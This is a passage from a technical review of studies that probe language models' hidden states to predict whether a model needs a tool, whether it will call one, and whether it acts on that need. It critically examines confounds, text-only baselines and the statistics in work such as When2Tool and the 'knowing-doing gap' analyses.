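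Seo and colleagues conclude that predictors use more information about the model once the shortcuts are removed, but this doesn't hold for Explain, which asks for long answers. There, the predictors' lead over the baseline fell from 15 points to 7. The conclusion is doubtful for Mintaka too. They report that the lead rose from 8.5 points to 11.2, but they seem to have subtracted the wrong baseline to get the first figure. Using the AUROC in their table gives 10.4, so the lead hardly changed.

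A hidden-state probe's lead over a text-only baseline is only a rough measure of the model's self-knowledge. Seo and colleagues treat AUROC as the sum of a question part and a model part, and subtract the text-only score to get the model part. If the small text encoder, sBERT, predicts success partly from how famous a subject is, the subtraction removes some real self-knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter model may also represent a question's topic and format in more detail than sBERT does, and the subtraction would wrongly count that extra detail as self-knowledge. The choice of encoder matters, since the OpenAI embeddings that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used mostly beat their hidden-state direction on TriviaQA.

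Hidden states weren't always the best source of model-specific information either. Seo and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for the first answer token. After the changes, this score reached 0.76 on Mintaka and 0.73 on ParaRel, slightly above the hidden-state network on both. The score doesn't obviously depend on the question's topic, which may be why it still worked when the topics changed.

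Fixed labels create a more basic version of the same confound. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 20 models could identify unanswerable questions. Seo and colleagues object that a question such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" has the same label for a model of any size, so a model can classify it correctly through reading comprehension, without self-knowledge. The same objection applies to the labels Li and colleagues used to test MeCo, which were also fixed.

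A search trigger can be designed to use only the question. *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2023) collects training questions that the model can and can't handle by itself, and compares four ways to judge a new question. Two ask the language model, either directly or with examples from both groups. The other two replace the model with a small trained classifier or a nearest-neighbour search, which classifies the new question by the most similar collected questions. Adaptive-RAG also relies on a separate classifier.

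These triggers are trained on a model's record of successes and failures, so they can be specific to that model without using its hidden states. If one of them works as well as a probe, an operator can use it with a commercial model that doesn't expose its internals.

### The controls in When2Tool

Sun and colleagues' probe predicted tool need with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. In one of several controls, they scored it separately on the easy, medium and hard tasks, so that telling the levels apart couldn't raise its score. The AUROC stayed between 0.83 and 0.96. But difficulty also varies within a level. The easy tasks include 20 + 20, 235 × 48 and the MD5 hash of "hello", a 32-character code that a model could hardly compute but might have memorised. A probe could therefore score well within a level by recognising the 15 environments and learning the failure rate of each. Comparing tasks from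 the same environment and level would be a stricter test.

As another control, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, using difficulty labels instead of need labels. They labelled easy tasks 0 and hard tasks 1, and left out the medium ones. In the training data, the model solved 73.6% of the easy tasks and failed 78.1% of the hard ones, so the difficulty labels agree with the need labels about three-quarters of the time. The harness then used each probe to choose whether the model's reply would open by announcing a direct answer or a tool call. It chose the tool call when the probe's probability was above a cut-off.

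| Labels used to train the probe | Cut-off | Correct answers | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 0.5 | 88.5% | 0.582 |
| Easy or hard | 0.3 | 85.5% | 0.644 |
| Need | 0.7 | 84.8% | 0.456 |
| Easy or hard | 0.7 | 82.2% | 0.469 |

In each of these pairs, the need probe gave about 3 points more accuracy with slightly fewer calls, but neither probe was better at every setting. The difficulty probe also had only 600 training examples instead of 900. This probably matters little, because the need probe's AUROC for this model fell only from 0.948 to 0.943 when Sun and colleagues trained it on three-quarters of the data. The missing medium tasks may matter more, because they lie near the point where the model starts to fail.

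The result shows that need labels are more useful than difficulty levels, and an operator should collect them. It is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, since both probes read the same hidden states. A rule that counts digits would also work better with need labels, because it could be fitted to this model's cut-off. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and none of their controls compares the probe with a text-only classifier.

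They also tested the probe on unfamiliar environments. For each of the three reasons for needing a tool, they trained it on three environments and tested it on all five. The trade-off between accuracy and the number of tool calls was close to the original probe's, and they conclude that the probe had learned general signals rather than shortcuts tied to an environment. However, three-fifths of the test tasks came from environments the probe had trained on, which would hide part of any drop on the other two environments. Cues can also carry over between environments that share a reason for needing a tool. For example, long numbers mark the hard cases in both the calculator and prime-number tasks.

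Transfer to ordinary trivia is harder, because trivia questions rarely contain long calculations. Sun and colleagues applied the When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B to six question-answering datasets without retraining it, and compared it with probes trained on half of each dataset.

| Question set | Test questions | AUROC, When2Tool probe | AUROC, probe trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 250 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
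| TriviaQA | 250 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 250 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 250 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bamboogle | 63 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| MuSiQue | 250 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

This is the study's best evidence that the probe detects more than the size of a calculation. The transferred signal could still be the familiarity of names, because When2Tool's knowledge tasks contrast well-known facts with invented ones. A text-only classifier trained on When2Tool and applied to the same six sets would show how much of the transfer comes from wording. The odd result on MuSiQue may come from having too few successes to learn from, since the model answered only 8.8% of its questions correctly when told not to use tools.

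### Arithmetic and TruthfulQA

Cheng and colleagues found that probes for need did worse where the wording of the question hides its difficulty, as would be expected if the probes rely on visible difficulty. They trained a linear probe at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. On arithmetic, the MCC on held-out questions exceeded 0.4 over broad regions of the middle and late layers for most of their four models. On TruthfulQA, it exceeded 0.4 mainly in the two Llama models, and only near the last token in the middle and late layers. They suggest that the signal is easier to find when difficulty shows in the form of the question, as when an expression gets longer.

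TruthfulQA is also much smaller, with about 570 questions left for training after 30% are held back, compared with 2,800 for arithmetic. But size can't be the whole explanation, because probes for the tool-call decision passed 0.4 over broad regions on both datasets, using the same hidden states and number of questions as the probes for whether a search is needed. The strict labels may also contribute, because a single wrong answer labels a question as needing a search even if the model usually gets it right, and no obvious cue would mark such a question.

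### The needed tool or the topic of the request

Probes that predict which tool a request needs have a similar weakness. A question about the weather in Tokyo points to the weather tool by its topic, whatever the model is about to do. Wu and colleagues examined this with tool vectors. A tool vector t_k is the average hidden state at the last prompt token over requests that need tool k. For a new request with hidden state h, the method picks the tool with the highest cosine similarity:

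cos(h, t_k) = (h · t_k) / (‖h‖ ‖t_k‖)

They tried it on BFCL, a benchmark for tool calls, and left each test request out of the averages. The table compares the tool picked this way with the tool the model named. The base models are the versions before they were trained as assistants.

| Model | Model writes the correct tool | Tool vectors pick the correct tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3% | 75% |
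| Gemma 3 12B, base | 5% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B, assistant | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B, assistant | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 90% | 53% |

A sentence encoder that received only the request, without the list of tools, picked the correct tool 81% of the time. Only the Llama base model did better, by one percentage point. On MetaTool, where each request comes with ten similar tools, the encoder was right 75% of the time, while predictions from the hidden states of three assistant models were right 43%, 72% and 77% of the time.

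The base models strengthen the case that the probes read the topic of the request. Their hidden states identified the tool well, even though the models almost never wrote the correct call. Wu and colleagues wrote the start of the call for them, in case they had failed only at the format. This didn't help Gemma, and the base version of Qwen 3 4B wrote good calls with or without it. If a model can't call the weather tool but its hidden state still identifies that tool, the hidden state probably reflects that the request is about the weather.

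Two further tests show that the hidden state reflects more than the topic of the request. In one, Wu and colleagues kept the request the same but deleted the tool it asked for from the list. In 35 cases across three models, the model then named another tool on the list. The researchers tested whether the hidden state before or after the deletion better predicted which of the 14 remaining tools the model named. At the last layer, the state after the deletion predicted the tool correctly in 22 cases and the state before it in 7. Exactly one of the two was correct in 21 cases, and in 18 of those it was the later state, an imbalance that chance would produce less than twice in a thousand tries. At a middle layer, the later state was correct in 10 of 12 such cases.

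An encoder given only the request gets the same input before and after the deletion, so it can't account for the change. The hidden state at the end of the prompt evidently combines the request with the available tools. However, it predicted the replacement in only 22 of the 35 cases, and a better text-only method could also use the tool list, since that is text too.

The other test kept the topic constant. Using airline customer-service conversations, Wu and colleagues trained probes to predict which of five to nine airline tools the model was about to call. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 89% across five models. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 8% to 25%, and probes given random numbers instead of hidden states reached 18% to 42%. When the researchers replaced the tool names with anonymous tags, a probe trained with one assignment of tags worked equally well with another. The signal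 therefore doesn't depend on the broad topic or on a tool's name. The conversation might still reveal the next step, for example when a customer has just supplied a booking number, and these controls don't test for that.

### What remains after the controls

Hidden states contain information that the text-only predictors in these studies missed. On factual questions, Seo and colleagues found that hidden-state probes beat text-only predictors by 7 to 18 AUROC points after removing the shortcuts they could identify. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia also worked on simple sums, where the text-only predictor did no better than guessing. The probes in *Structured but Silent* also beat text classifiers on misleadingly worded requests, although the probes' labels weren't specific to a model.

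There is less evidence for calculators and code interpreters. When2Tool reports a high AUROC but no text-only score to compare it with, so it is unclear how much of the AUROC comes from the wording of the questions. The probes score higher on arithmetic than on trivia, as one would expect if a good part of their performance came from difficulty that is visible in the question.

This distinction may not matter to an operator whose users keep asking the same kinds of question, since a predictor that works by counting digits still saves calls. It matters more when the questions change. On ParaRel, the text-only predictor's score fell 25 points on new subject areas and the hidden-state network's fell 18, so an operator should retest either kind before relying on it for new traffic.

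What a probe detects also affects how to interpret a wrong decision, such as skipping a calculator the model needed. If the probe detects the model's estimate of its own ability, the model failed to act on information it had. If the probe detects only the length of the numbers, the model may never have formed such an estimate.

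## Do models act on the need that probes find?

Even if a model's hidden state shows that it will fail without a tool, the model might not use that information when deciding whether to call one. Cheng and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each model's need for a tool with its calls on the same questions, and trained one probe to predict the need and another to predict the call. They concluded that the models have a "knowing-doing gap", in which the hidden state often encodes the need for a tool but the model fails to call one.

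### How often need and calls disagree

The researchers tested the models on 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator as the tool, and on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, with search as the tool. The arithmetic ranged from sums like 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 one-digit numbers, and 44% of the problems took many steps. A question counted as needing a tool if the model got at least one of ten unaided answers wrong. The researchers then made the tool available and checked, using greedy decoding, whether the model called it.

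Qwen3-8B's results on arithmetic were:

| | Called the calculator | Answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator needed | 438 | 140 |
| Calculator not needed | 1,526 | 1,896 |

The mismatch rate is the share of questions in the two cells where need and action disagree:

(140 + 1,526) / 4,000 ≈ 41.7%

More than nine in ten of these mismatches were needless calls. If the model had never used the calculator, its mismatch rate would have been 14.5%, because it needed the calculator for only 578 problems. Still, it called more often when it needed the calculator (76% of problems) than when it didn't (45%), which gives an MCC of about 0.22 between need and action. The same number of calls made at random would have produced a mismatch rate of about 49%.

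On arithmetic, the lowest mismatch rate among the four models was 26.5% and the highest was 54.0%. On TruthfulQA, the rates lay between 30.8% and 41.8%. The same model could overuse its tool on one dataset and underuse it on the other, so a general instruction to make fewer calls would reduce the overuse but worsen the underuse.

### Two directions in the hidden state

The need probe and the call probe are linear and read the same hidden state. Their weight vectors, w_need and w_call, point towards "needed" and "call" respectively. Cheng and colleagues compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are orthogonal. They reasoned that if a model simply acted on its assessment of need, the two directions should line up, at least in layers where both probes work well.

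In the two Qwen models, the cosine between the need and call directions on arithmetic was fairly high at many intermediate positions, but it fell close to zero in the late layers at the last prompt token, where the model produces its first output token. The Llama models also had low values there, as did all four models on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues think this explains the mismatch, because the need signal is nearly orthogonal to the call signal at the point where it would have to influence the output.

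They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 70B to check whether the pattern was limited to small models. The need probe reached an MCC of at least 0.4 at 86% of the tested positions on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA, where need was also harder to read in the smaller models. The call probe reached that level at 99% of positions on arithmetic and 90% on TruthfulQA. In the last layer, at the last prompt token, the cosine was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

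A cosine near zero is weak evidence of a broken link between need and action, because unrelated directions usually have a cosine near zero. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 when d is 4,096, as in Llama 3.1 8B. A need probe would probably have a similarly small cosine with a probe for an irrelevant property of the question.

Noise also pushes the cosine towards zero. If both probes contain the same true direction but each adds an independent random error three times as long as that direction, their expected cosine is about 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1. Errors of that size are plausible because each probe has thousands of weights and TruthfulQA has only about 570 training questions.

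Even without noise, probes with orthogonal weights can have correlated outputs. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state have a correlation of 0.9 across questions. If the need probe puts all its weight on one and the call probe on the other, the cosine between their weights is 0, but their scores before the sigmoid still have a correlation of 0.9. Measuring the correlation between the two probes' scores on new questions would be a more direct comparison.

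The labels also limit what the cosine between the two probes can show. If a model called a tool exactly when it needed one, the two sets of labels would be identical and so would the probes. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the labels have a correlation of only 0.22, so a low cosine partly reflects the mismatch already visible in the model's behaviour.

The best reply to these objections is the change across layers in the Qwen models. The cosine was much higher at intermediate layers than at the end, even though the questions, labels and number of dimensions were the same at every layer, so something about the representation changes. But the drop in cosine doesn't show that the need signal failed to influence the call. A middle layer could use the need signal to set the call signal in a new direction, and a late need probe would then read information the model had already used.

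### Where the errors arise

To locate the errors, Cheng and colleagues compared the need label, the need probe's prediction and the model's action for each question. They took the prediction from the last layer at the last prompt token and treated it as the model's belief about whether it needed a tool.

| Probe's prediction | Model's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the need label | Follows the prediction | Correct decision |
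| Contradicts the need label | Follows the prediction | Error in recognising need |
| Matches the need label | Contradicts the prediction | Error between need and action |
| Contradicts the need label | Contradicts the prediction | The two errors cancel out |

For both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on both datasets, mismatches between recognised need and action were by far the largest group of errors, and few errors were in recognising need. This is the main evidence for the claim that the models represent the need for a tool but don't act on it.

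Uncertainty about need doesn't seem to explain these mismatches. Need probes are least reliable near the point where a model starts to fail, and Sun and colleagues likewise found tasks of medium difficulty the hardest to classify. If uncertainty caused the mismatches, they should cluster where the probe's output is near 0.5. But when Cheng and colleagues compared that output with the probability that the model would call a tool, they found many mismatches where the output was close to 0 or 1.

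However, the tracing and the confidence check seem to cover every question, including the 70% used to train the probe. On those questions, an overfitted probe would give confident outputs and make few errors in recognising need, regardless of what it had learned about the model.

On new questions, recognition errors are probably more common. Qwen3-8B needed a search on 26.3% of TruthfulQA questions, and its need probe's MCC was mostly below 0.4 on held-out questions. A probe with an MCC of 0.4 that predicted "needed" for 26.3% of questions would be wrong on about 23% of them, which is hardly better than the 26.3% error rate from always predicting "not needed".

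A more basic problem is that any good predictor of need would produce the same pattern. For example, the probe could be replaced with a rule that uses only the length of a sum and is wrong about Qwen3-8B's need on 400 of the 4,000 arithmetic problems. The model's action disagrees with need on 1,666 problems, and the rule can be wrong on at most 400 of them. The other 1,266 or more, at least 76%, would count as mismatches between "belief" and action, even though the rule isn't part of the model.

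The tracing shows that, at least on these questions, the probe predicts when a call is needed better than the model's own calls do, but it doesn't show that the model believes a call is needed and ignores that belief.

### Are the mismatches really mistakes?

Because the need labels are strict, a question that a model answers correctly 95% of the time still has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of being labeled as needing a tool. If the model then answers directly, the researchers record a mistake, though the answer has a 95% chance of being right.

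The number of runs affects the labels more than the temperature does. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the share of problems needing the calculator was 10.2% with five runs, 14.4% with ten and 16.3% with fifteen. Changing one label changes the number of mismatches by at most one, so these shares limit how much the mismatch can change. If the five runs are a subset of the ten, Qwen3-8B's mismatch with five runs must be between about 37% and 46%. Going from ten runs to five lowered need on arithmetic by at most 7.0 points for any model, so even the lowest mismatch, 26.5%, couldn't fall below 19.5%. Mismatch therefore remains substantial after a moderate change in the labels. But requiring five correct runs is still strict, because a model that is right 95% of the time would get at least one of the five wrong in 23% of cases.

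The strict rule can't explain Qwen3-8B's 1,526 needless calls, either. They were all on problems that the model solved ten times out of ten, and a looser rule would only count more calls as needless. The objection is stronger for skipped calls.

Some calls labeled "not needed" may still be reasonable. A model that is right only 90% of the time will sometimes pass the ten-run test, so the label doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. A calculator is also fast and exact, and if calling it adds almost no time or expense, a model could sensibly do so even when the risk of error is small. Cheng and colleagues' labels measure need, but a sensible decision also depends on how much the tool would help and the time and expense of using it.

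Developers may also train models to prefer or avoid calls. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding training examples in which tools are switched on but the answers don't use them, with queries taken from easy maths and question-answering datasets. Such training teaches a model to answer directly when a question resembles an easy one. A problem like 867 × 671 is short enough to look easy, but a model that answers it directly can easily get a digit wrong.

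The search rates measured by Wu, Lee and colleagues suggest that models have such habits. They gave seven models the same 500 entities to describe and let each model decide when to search. The last column shows how often a search would have improved the answer.

| Model | Searched | Search would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 39% |
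| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 59% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | 95% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 57% |

The models' search rates ranged from never to always, while the share of useful searches varied only from 39% to 61%. Differences in what the models knew can't explain the spread in search rates. The harness may explain some of it, since Gemma used a custom prompt and GPT-5.5 ran through OpenAI's own interface, but Mistral and Llama 3.2 3B both used their native tool-calling formats.

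A general preference for calling doesn't fully explain the mismatches. Qwen3-8B skipped 24% of the needed calls, whereas a model with an accurate estimate of need and a strong tendency to call would make many needless calls but rarely skip a needed one. Some of the skipped calls may reflect the strict labels, but the model also seems to separate needed from needless calls poorly when it acts. The mismatches at confident probe outputs are weaker evidence against this explanation, because a strong enough preference could override a clear signal.

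A similar problem affects refusals. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a LessWrong post, reports that a linear probe at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. The model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. It may have failed to use the information, or its training may have favoured attempting an answer over refusing.

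In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents moving through small grid worlds described in text. They found that the agents' hidden states and self-reports often reflected relevant information more reliably than their actions did. They caution that these measurements alone don't identify why a particular action failed.

### Comparing what models say with what they do

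If a model says it doesn't need a tool and then calls one, the mismatch is visible without a probe. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested for such mismatches in 18 models, including commercial ones whose hidden states outsiders can't read. In one condition, they stopped the model from doing the task and asked it to list the tools it would need. In the other, they let it do the task and recorded which tools it used.

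The dataset has 1,076 tasks, including 310 that require outside tools and 398 that require none, such as translation. The rest mix the two. For each type, the table gives the share of tasks on which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and the share on which it judged wrongly but acted correctly.

| Model | Tools required: judged right, acted wrong | Tools required: judged wrong, acted right | No tools required: judged right, acted wrong | No tools required: judged wrong, acted right |
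|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, instruction-tuned | 43.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 4.3% | 2.4% | 19.9% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.7% | 0.7% | 7.8% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | 20.7% | 4.8% | 38.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 6.1% | 2.3% | 42.0% | 8.3% |

When a task required a tool, the models usually judged this correctly, and most of their errors came from not acting on that judgment. Reasoning nearly eliminated this problem for Qwen3-235B. Reasoning helped less when the right decision was not to use a tool. GPT-5 judged correctly on 94% of those tasks but still called a tool on about two-fifths of them.

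On tasks that required no tools, the instruction-tuned Qwen model and GPT-4.1 often answered that they would need a tool, then correctly did not call one. When a model's answer about needing a tool conflicts with its action, the action is therefore not always the mistake.

Li, Yue and colleagues labelled each tool as external or internal with a fixed set of rules, so the same standard of need applies to all 18 models. They acknowledge that a newer model might be able to do some of the "external" tasks itself. Some of the errors in acting on tasks that required tools may also come from choosing the wrong tool rather than failing to call one.

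Wu, Lee and colleagues also asked models whether they needed help, without mentioning tools, and compared the answers with later calls. GPT-OSS-120B mostly called a tool when it had answered that it needed help. GPT-5.5 sometimes called one after answering that it didn't, and Llama 3.2 3B searched every time, whatever it had answered. How closely calls match stated need seems to depend on the model.

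Models may also fail to act on information they seem to have outside tool use. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss this problem for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, and list three possible explanations: the ability may be missing, it may be present but unused without a prompt, or the model may represent the relevant facts without connecting them to its choice of action. They note that prompting the model to consider another person's beliefs can improve its behaviour, which supports the idea that the ability was present but unused.

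Cheng and colleagues ran a similar check for tools. They asked the model to say whether a tool was necessary, "yes" or "no", and then to answer the question. The table gives the MCC between that reply and the need label, and the share of questions on which the model's tool use contradicted its reply.

| Model | Arithmetic: MCC | Arithmetic: contradicted reply | TruthfulQA: MCC | TruthfulQA: contradicted reply |
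|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 5.4% | undefined | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 | 19.6% | −0.04 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.23 | 3.9% | 0.19 | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.20 | 2.1% | 0.05 | 13.3% |

The models mostly acted on their stated judgements of need, but those judgements predicted actual need poorly. Llama 3.1 8B judged "no" for every TruthfulQA question, which leaves its MCC undefined, and it made no calls. Qwen3-8B's stated judgement on arithmetic was about as accurate as its unprompted calls, which had an MCC of 0.22.

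Asking the models whether they needed a tool also changed their calls. Qwen3-8B made a different choice on 49% of the arithmetic problems than it did with the original prompt. Cheng and colleagues prefer probes as a measure of what the model recognises, arguing that models are bad at describing their internal processes and that self-assessment differs from solving the problem. But the result also weakens the claim that the models know when they need a tool, because they mostly failed to report the need when asked directly, even though a probe could extract it from the hidden state.

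## Is the tool-call decision visible before the model starts to reason?

Researchers can also train probes to predict whether a model will call a tool, regardless of whether it needs one. With reasoning switched off, a probe's success is unsurprising because the first output token determines whether the model makes the call. A reasoning model, however, writes hundreds of tokens between the prompt and the call. If a probe can still predict the call from the prompt's hidden states alone, the model may have decided before reasoning, or the prompt may make the outcome easy to predict.

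### Forecasting behaviour many tokens ahead

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested such forecasts on behaviour other than tool calls. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer multiple-choice questions by writing an explanation and then its choice. One question asked whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit or resorb bone. The model explained that these cells break down bone, then chose option B. They used a linear probe at the last prompt token, in layer 18 of 32, to predict that choice before the explanation began.

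The probe beat chance on all eight question sets, but its accuracy varied widely. Ashok and May therefore let it abstain, using conformal prediction. This method uses labelled examples that the classifier hasn't trained on to find a cut-off for trusting its scores, and assumes that new examples will resemble them. They chose the lowest probability q for which

(correct predictions with probability ≥ q) / (all predictions with probability ≥ q) ≥ 0.9

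Suppose 500 predictions have a probability of at least 0.7 and 430 of them are correct. That is 86%, which is too low, so q must be higher than 0.7. If 400 predictions have a probability of at least 0.8 and 364 of them are correct, the share is 91%, which is high enough to set q to 0.8. When the probe's top probability for a new question is at least q, the system returns the probe's answer and the model generates no text. Otherwise, the model generates an explanation and an answer as usual.

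Across 27 datasets, which also covered tasks such as sentiment and fact checking, this reduced computation by an average of 65%. Accuracy fell by 1.34 points in the worst case but rose by about half a point on average. When Ashok and May trained the probes on other datasets for the same task, the reduction grew to 81%, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points.

The behaviour closest to a tool call was declining to answer. The model reasoned about a question and then either answered it or judged it unanswerable. The probe made confident predictions for over 15% of the questions in one dataset and 44% in another, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct. It also made confident predictions for 83% of the harmful and harmless requests.

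The standard guarantee of conformal prediction covers all questions together, not specifically those for which a probe makes a forecast, although Ashok and May describe the error rate as provably limited. In one test, where the probe forecast whether the model would follow a required JSON format, its confident forecasts were right as little as 84% of the time, below the 90% target.

The average rise in accuracy suggests that the probe does more than detect a choice the model has already made. Accuracy can rise only if the probe sometimes predicts a correct answer that the model wouldn't have given. In those cases, the probe classifies the question itself, using information about it in the hidden state.

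The probes couldn't predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. Ashok and May think that such a prediction requires knowledge the model lacks. This suggests that whether an agent will call a tool may be easier to predict from its hidden states than whether it needs one.

### Probes before and during the reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the idea to tool calls, mainly with two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their main benchmark, NVIDIA's When2Call, has 3,652 multiple-choice examples and 300 more whose responses are graded by a language model. Each example pairs a request with a list of tools, which may be empty. The right action is to call a tool in about 57% of the examples, to answer directly in 12%, to ask for missing information in 14%, and to tell the user that the tools can't help in 17%. The researchers built another test set from BFCL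 by mixing requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that none can.

They recorded each model's reasoning trace and final action. They then trained separate linear probes for a sample of layers and for nine token positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the trace.

Before any reasoning, the probes' AUROC at the best layer was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases, though picking the best layer slightly inflates these scores. AUROC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning trace, then rose to nearly 1.0 by the end. The earliest and final probes made the same prediction in over 80% of cases. For GPT-OSS-20B, early probes also predicted well and AUROC also dipped, but the early and final probes agreed less often.

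The agreement figure adds little to the AUROC because the final probe matches the model's actual decision almost perfectly, which makes agreement with it nearly the same as the early probe's accuracy. The final probe's match is unsurprising, since the decision usually appears in the trace by then.

Esakkiraja and colleagues attribute the dip to uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. Another possible explanation is that the decision is harder to detect from the token the probe reads there. Just before the reasoning, the probe always reads a token at the same place in the template. At the 5% mark, it might read "user" in one trace and "function" in another, so the hidden states differ for reasons unrelated to the decision. Average trace lengths in the reported groups ranged from about 160 to 1,060 tokens. In traces of those lengths, the 5% mark falls between the 8th and 53rd token, where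 the model may still be restating the request. Averaging the hidden states over a sentence would show whether the dip persists.

### Predictable or already decided?

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode their choice of action before they deliberate in text, and ask whether some of the reasoning is performative. But predicting a choice accurately doesn't show that the model has already made it. Someone with a calculator can predict that a careful student will get 408 for 17 × 24, even though the student reaches that answer only by working it out.

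For many tool-call prompts, a person who read the prompt would make the same forecast as the probe. One prompt asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" but lists only a tool for setting the volume. The probe put the probability of a call at 0.16. The model reasoned that the tool can't play music and didn't call it. Another prompt asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton and lists a tool that searches for hair stylists by city. The probe put the probability at 0.9992, and the model called the tool.

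If a model takes the right action on 85% of prompts, someone who can always work out the right action from the text will predict the model's decision 85% of the time, without access to its hidden states. That would be enough to reach the level of agreement that Esakkiraja and colleagues report. Their main results include no text-only baseline, so we can't tell from them how much of the AUROC comes from whether a listed tool fits the request. The BFCL set is especially open to this objection because its two kinds of example differ in that respect.

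A sharper test would score the early probe only on prompts where the model wrongly calls a tool or wrongly fails to call one. Researchers could find these prompts with When2Call, which gives the correct action for every prompt. A probe that had learned only which action is correct would be wrong on all of them, while a probe that read the model's own decision would still predict what the model does.

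When the early and final predictions differ, which happens in up to a fifth of cases, the model may have changed its decision while reasoning, or the early probe may have been wrong. Running each prompt many times would help distinguish these explanations. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to a call on one run and a direct answer on the next, even though the hidden state before the first reasoning token is identical. If a prompt leads to a call in 70% of runs, no early probe can be right about more than 70% of them, and the decision must be settled later. If every run ends in the same action, an early decision is more plausible, but the model may still need the reasoning to reach it.

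Qwen3-4B can run with or without reasoning, so comparing its decisions in the two modes would test that last possibility. Reasoning seems to change some decisions, since the related Qwen3-14B made fewer calls when Sun and colleagues had it reason first. Ashok and May argue more generally that if an explanation influences the answer that follows, the prompt's hidden states can't always contain enough information to predict that answer.

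The probe results are therefore at least as consistent with an early leaning that reasoning usually confirms as with a finished decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues also flipped some decisions by steering along the early direction. This shows that the direction can influence the outcome, but not that the outcome was already fixed.

### Later steps of a task

Later in a task, an agent's prompt also contains its earlier calls and their results. These give a probe more information, but a text-only predictor can use them too.

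The probes that Tatsat and Shater trained on sparse features matched the reference solution's next action on 75% of test steps for GPT-OSS-20B and 71% for Gemma 3 27B. Probes on the raw hidden states reached 82% and 81%. About half of the test steps called for a tool.

The results can also be used to check whether the feature probe detects the model's decision to call a tool. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS-20B failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps where the reference solution called one. The probe flagged about 75% of these missed calls as needing a tool. In the main test, it flagged 74% of all steps that needed a tool, whether or not the model would have called one. If the probe detected the model's decision, it should have flagged far fewer of the missed calls. It seems instead to detect situations that need a tool, whatever the model is about to do, which is what an operator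 looking for missed calls would want.

The table shows how the probe's estimated probability that a tool is needed changes from step to step in one recorded task, a series of requests for financial data.

| Request | First step | Later steps on the same request |
|---|---|---|
| Upcoming stock-market listings | 0.846 | 0.252 |
| Johnson & Johnson earnings dates | 0.632 | 0.163, 0.040 |
| Brookdale balance sheet | 0.548 | 0.129 |
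| The Trade Desk balance sheet | 0.656 | 0.076 |
| Tesla income statement | 0.881 | 0.202 |

The probe's predicted probability of a tool call is high when the user asks for new data and falls at the following steps, presumably because the data has arrived. A rule that only checked whether the latest message came from the user or a tool might produce a similar pattern. Tatsat and Shater don't compare their probes with such a rule. The probe's strongest features don't exclude this explanation, since their labels include "numbers and numerical data" and "punctuation, numbers, list sequences".

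They also applied the probes to multi-step tasks from BFCL without retraining. The probes agreed with the reference on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS-20B and 77.7% for Gemma. However, about 88% of the steps called for a tool, so a monitor that always reported "tool needed" would have matched the GPT-OSS probe and beaten the Gemma probe by about 10 points. The 88% is calculated from how often GPT-OSS-20B acted as the reference did, which was on 89.2% of the steps that called for a tool, 43.7% of those that didn't, and 83.6% overall. The figures for Gemma give the same share.

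The airline probe of Wu and colleagues uses the model's own next call as its label. The conversations come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The probe was at least 32 points more accurate than always guessing the most common tool. But it read the hidden state immediately before the tool's name, when the model had already begun to write the call. It therefore predicts which tool the model will name, not whether the model will call one, and it gives little evidence of how early the choice arises.

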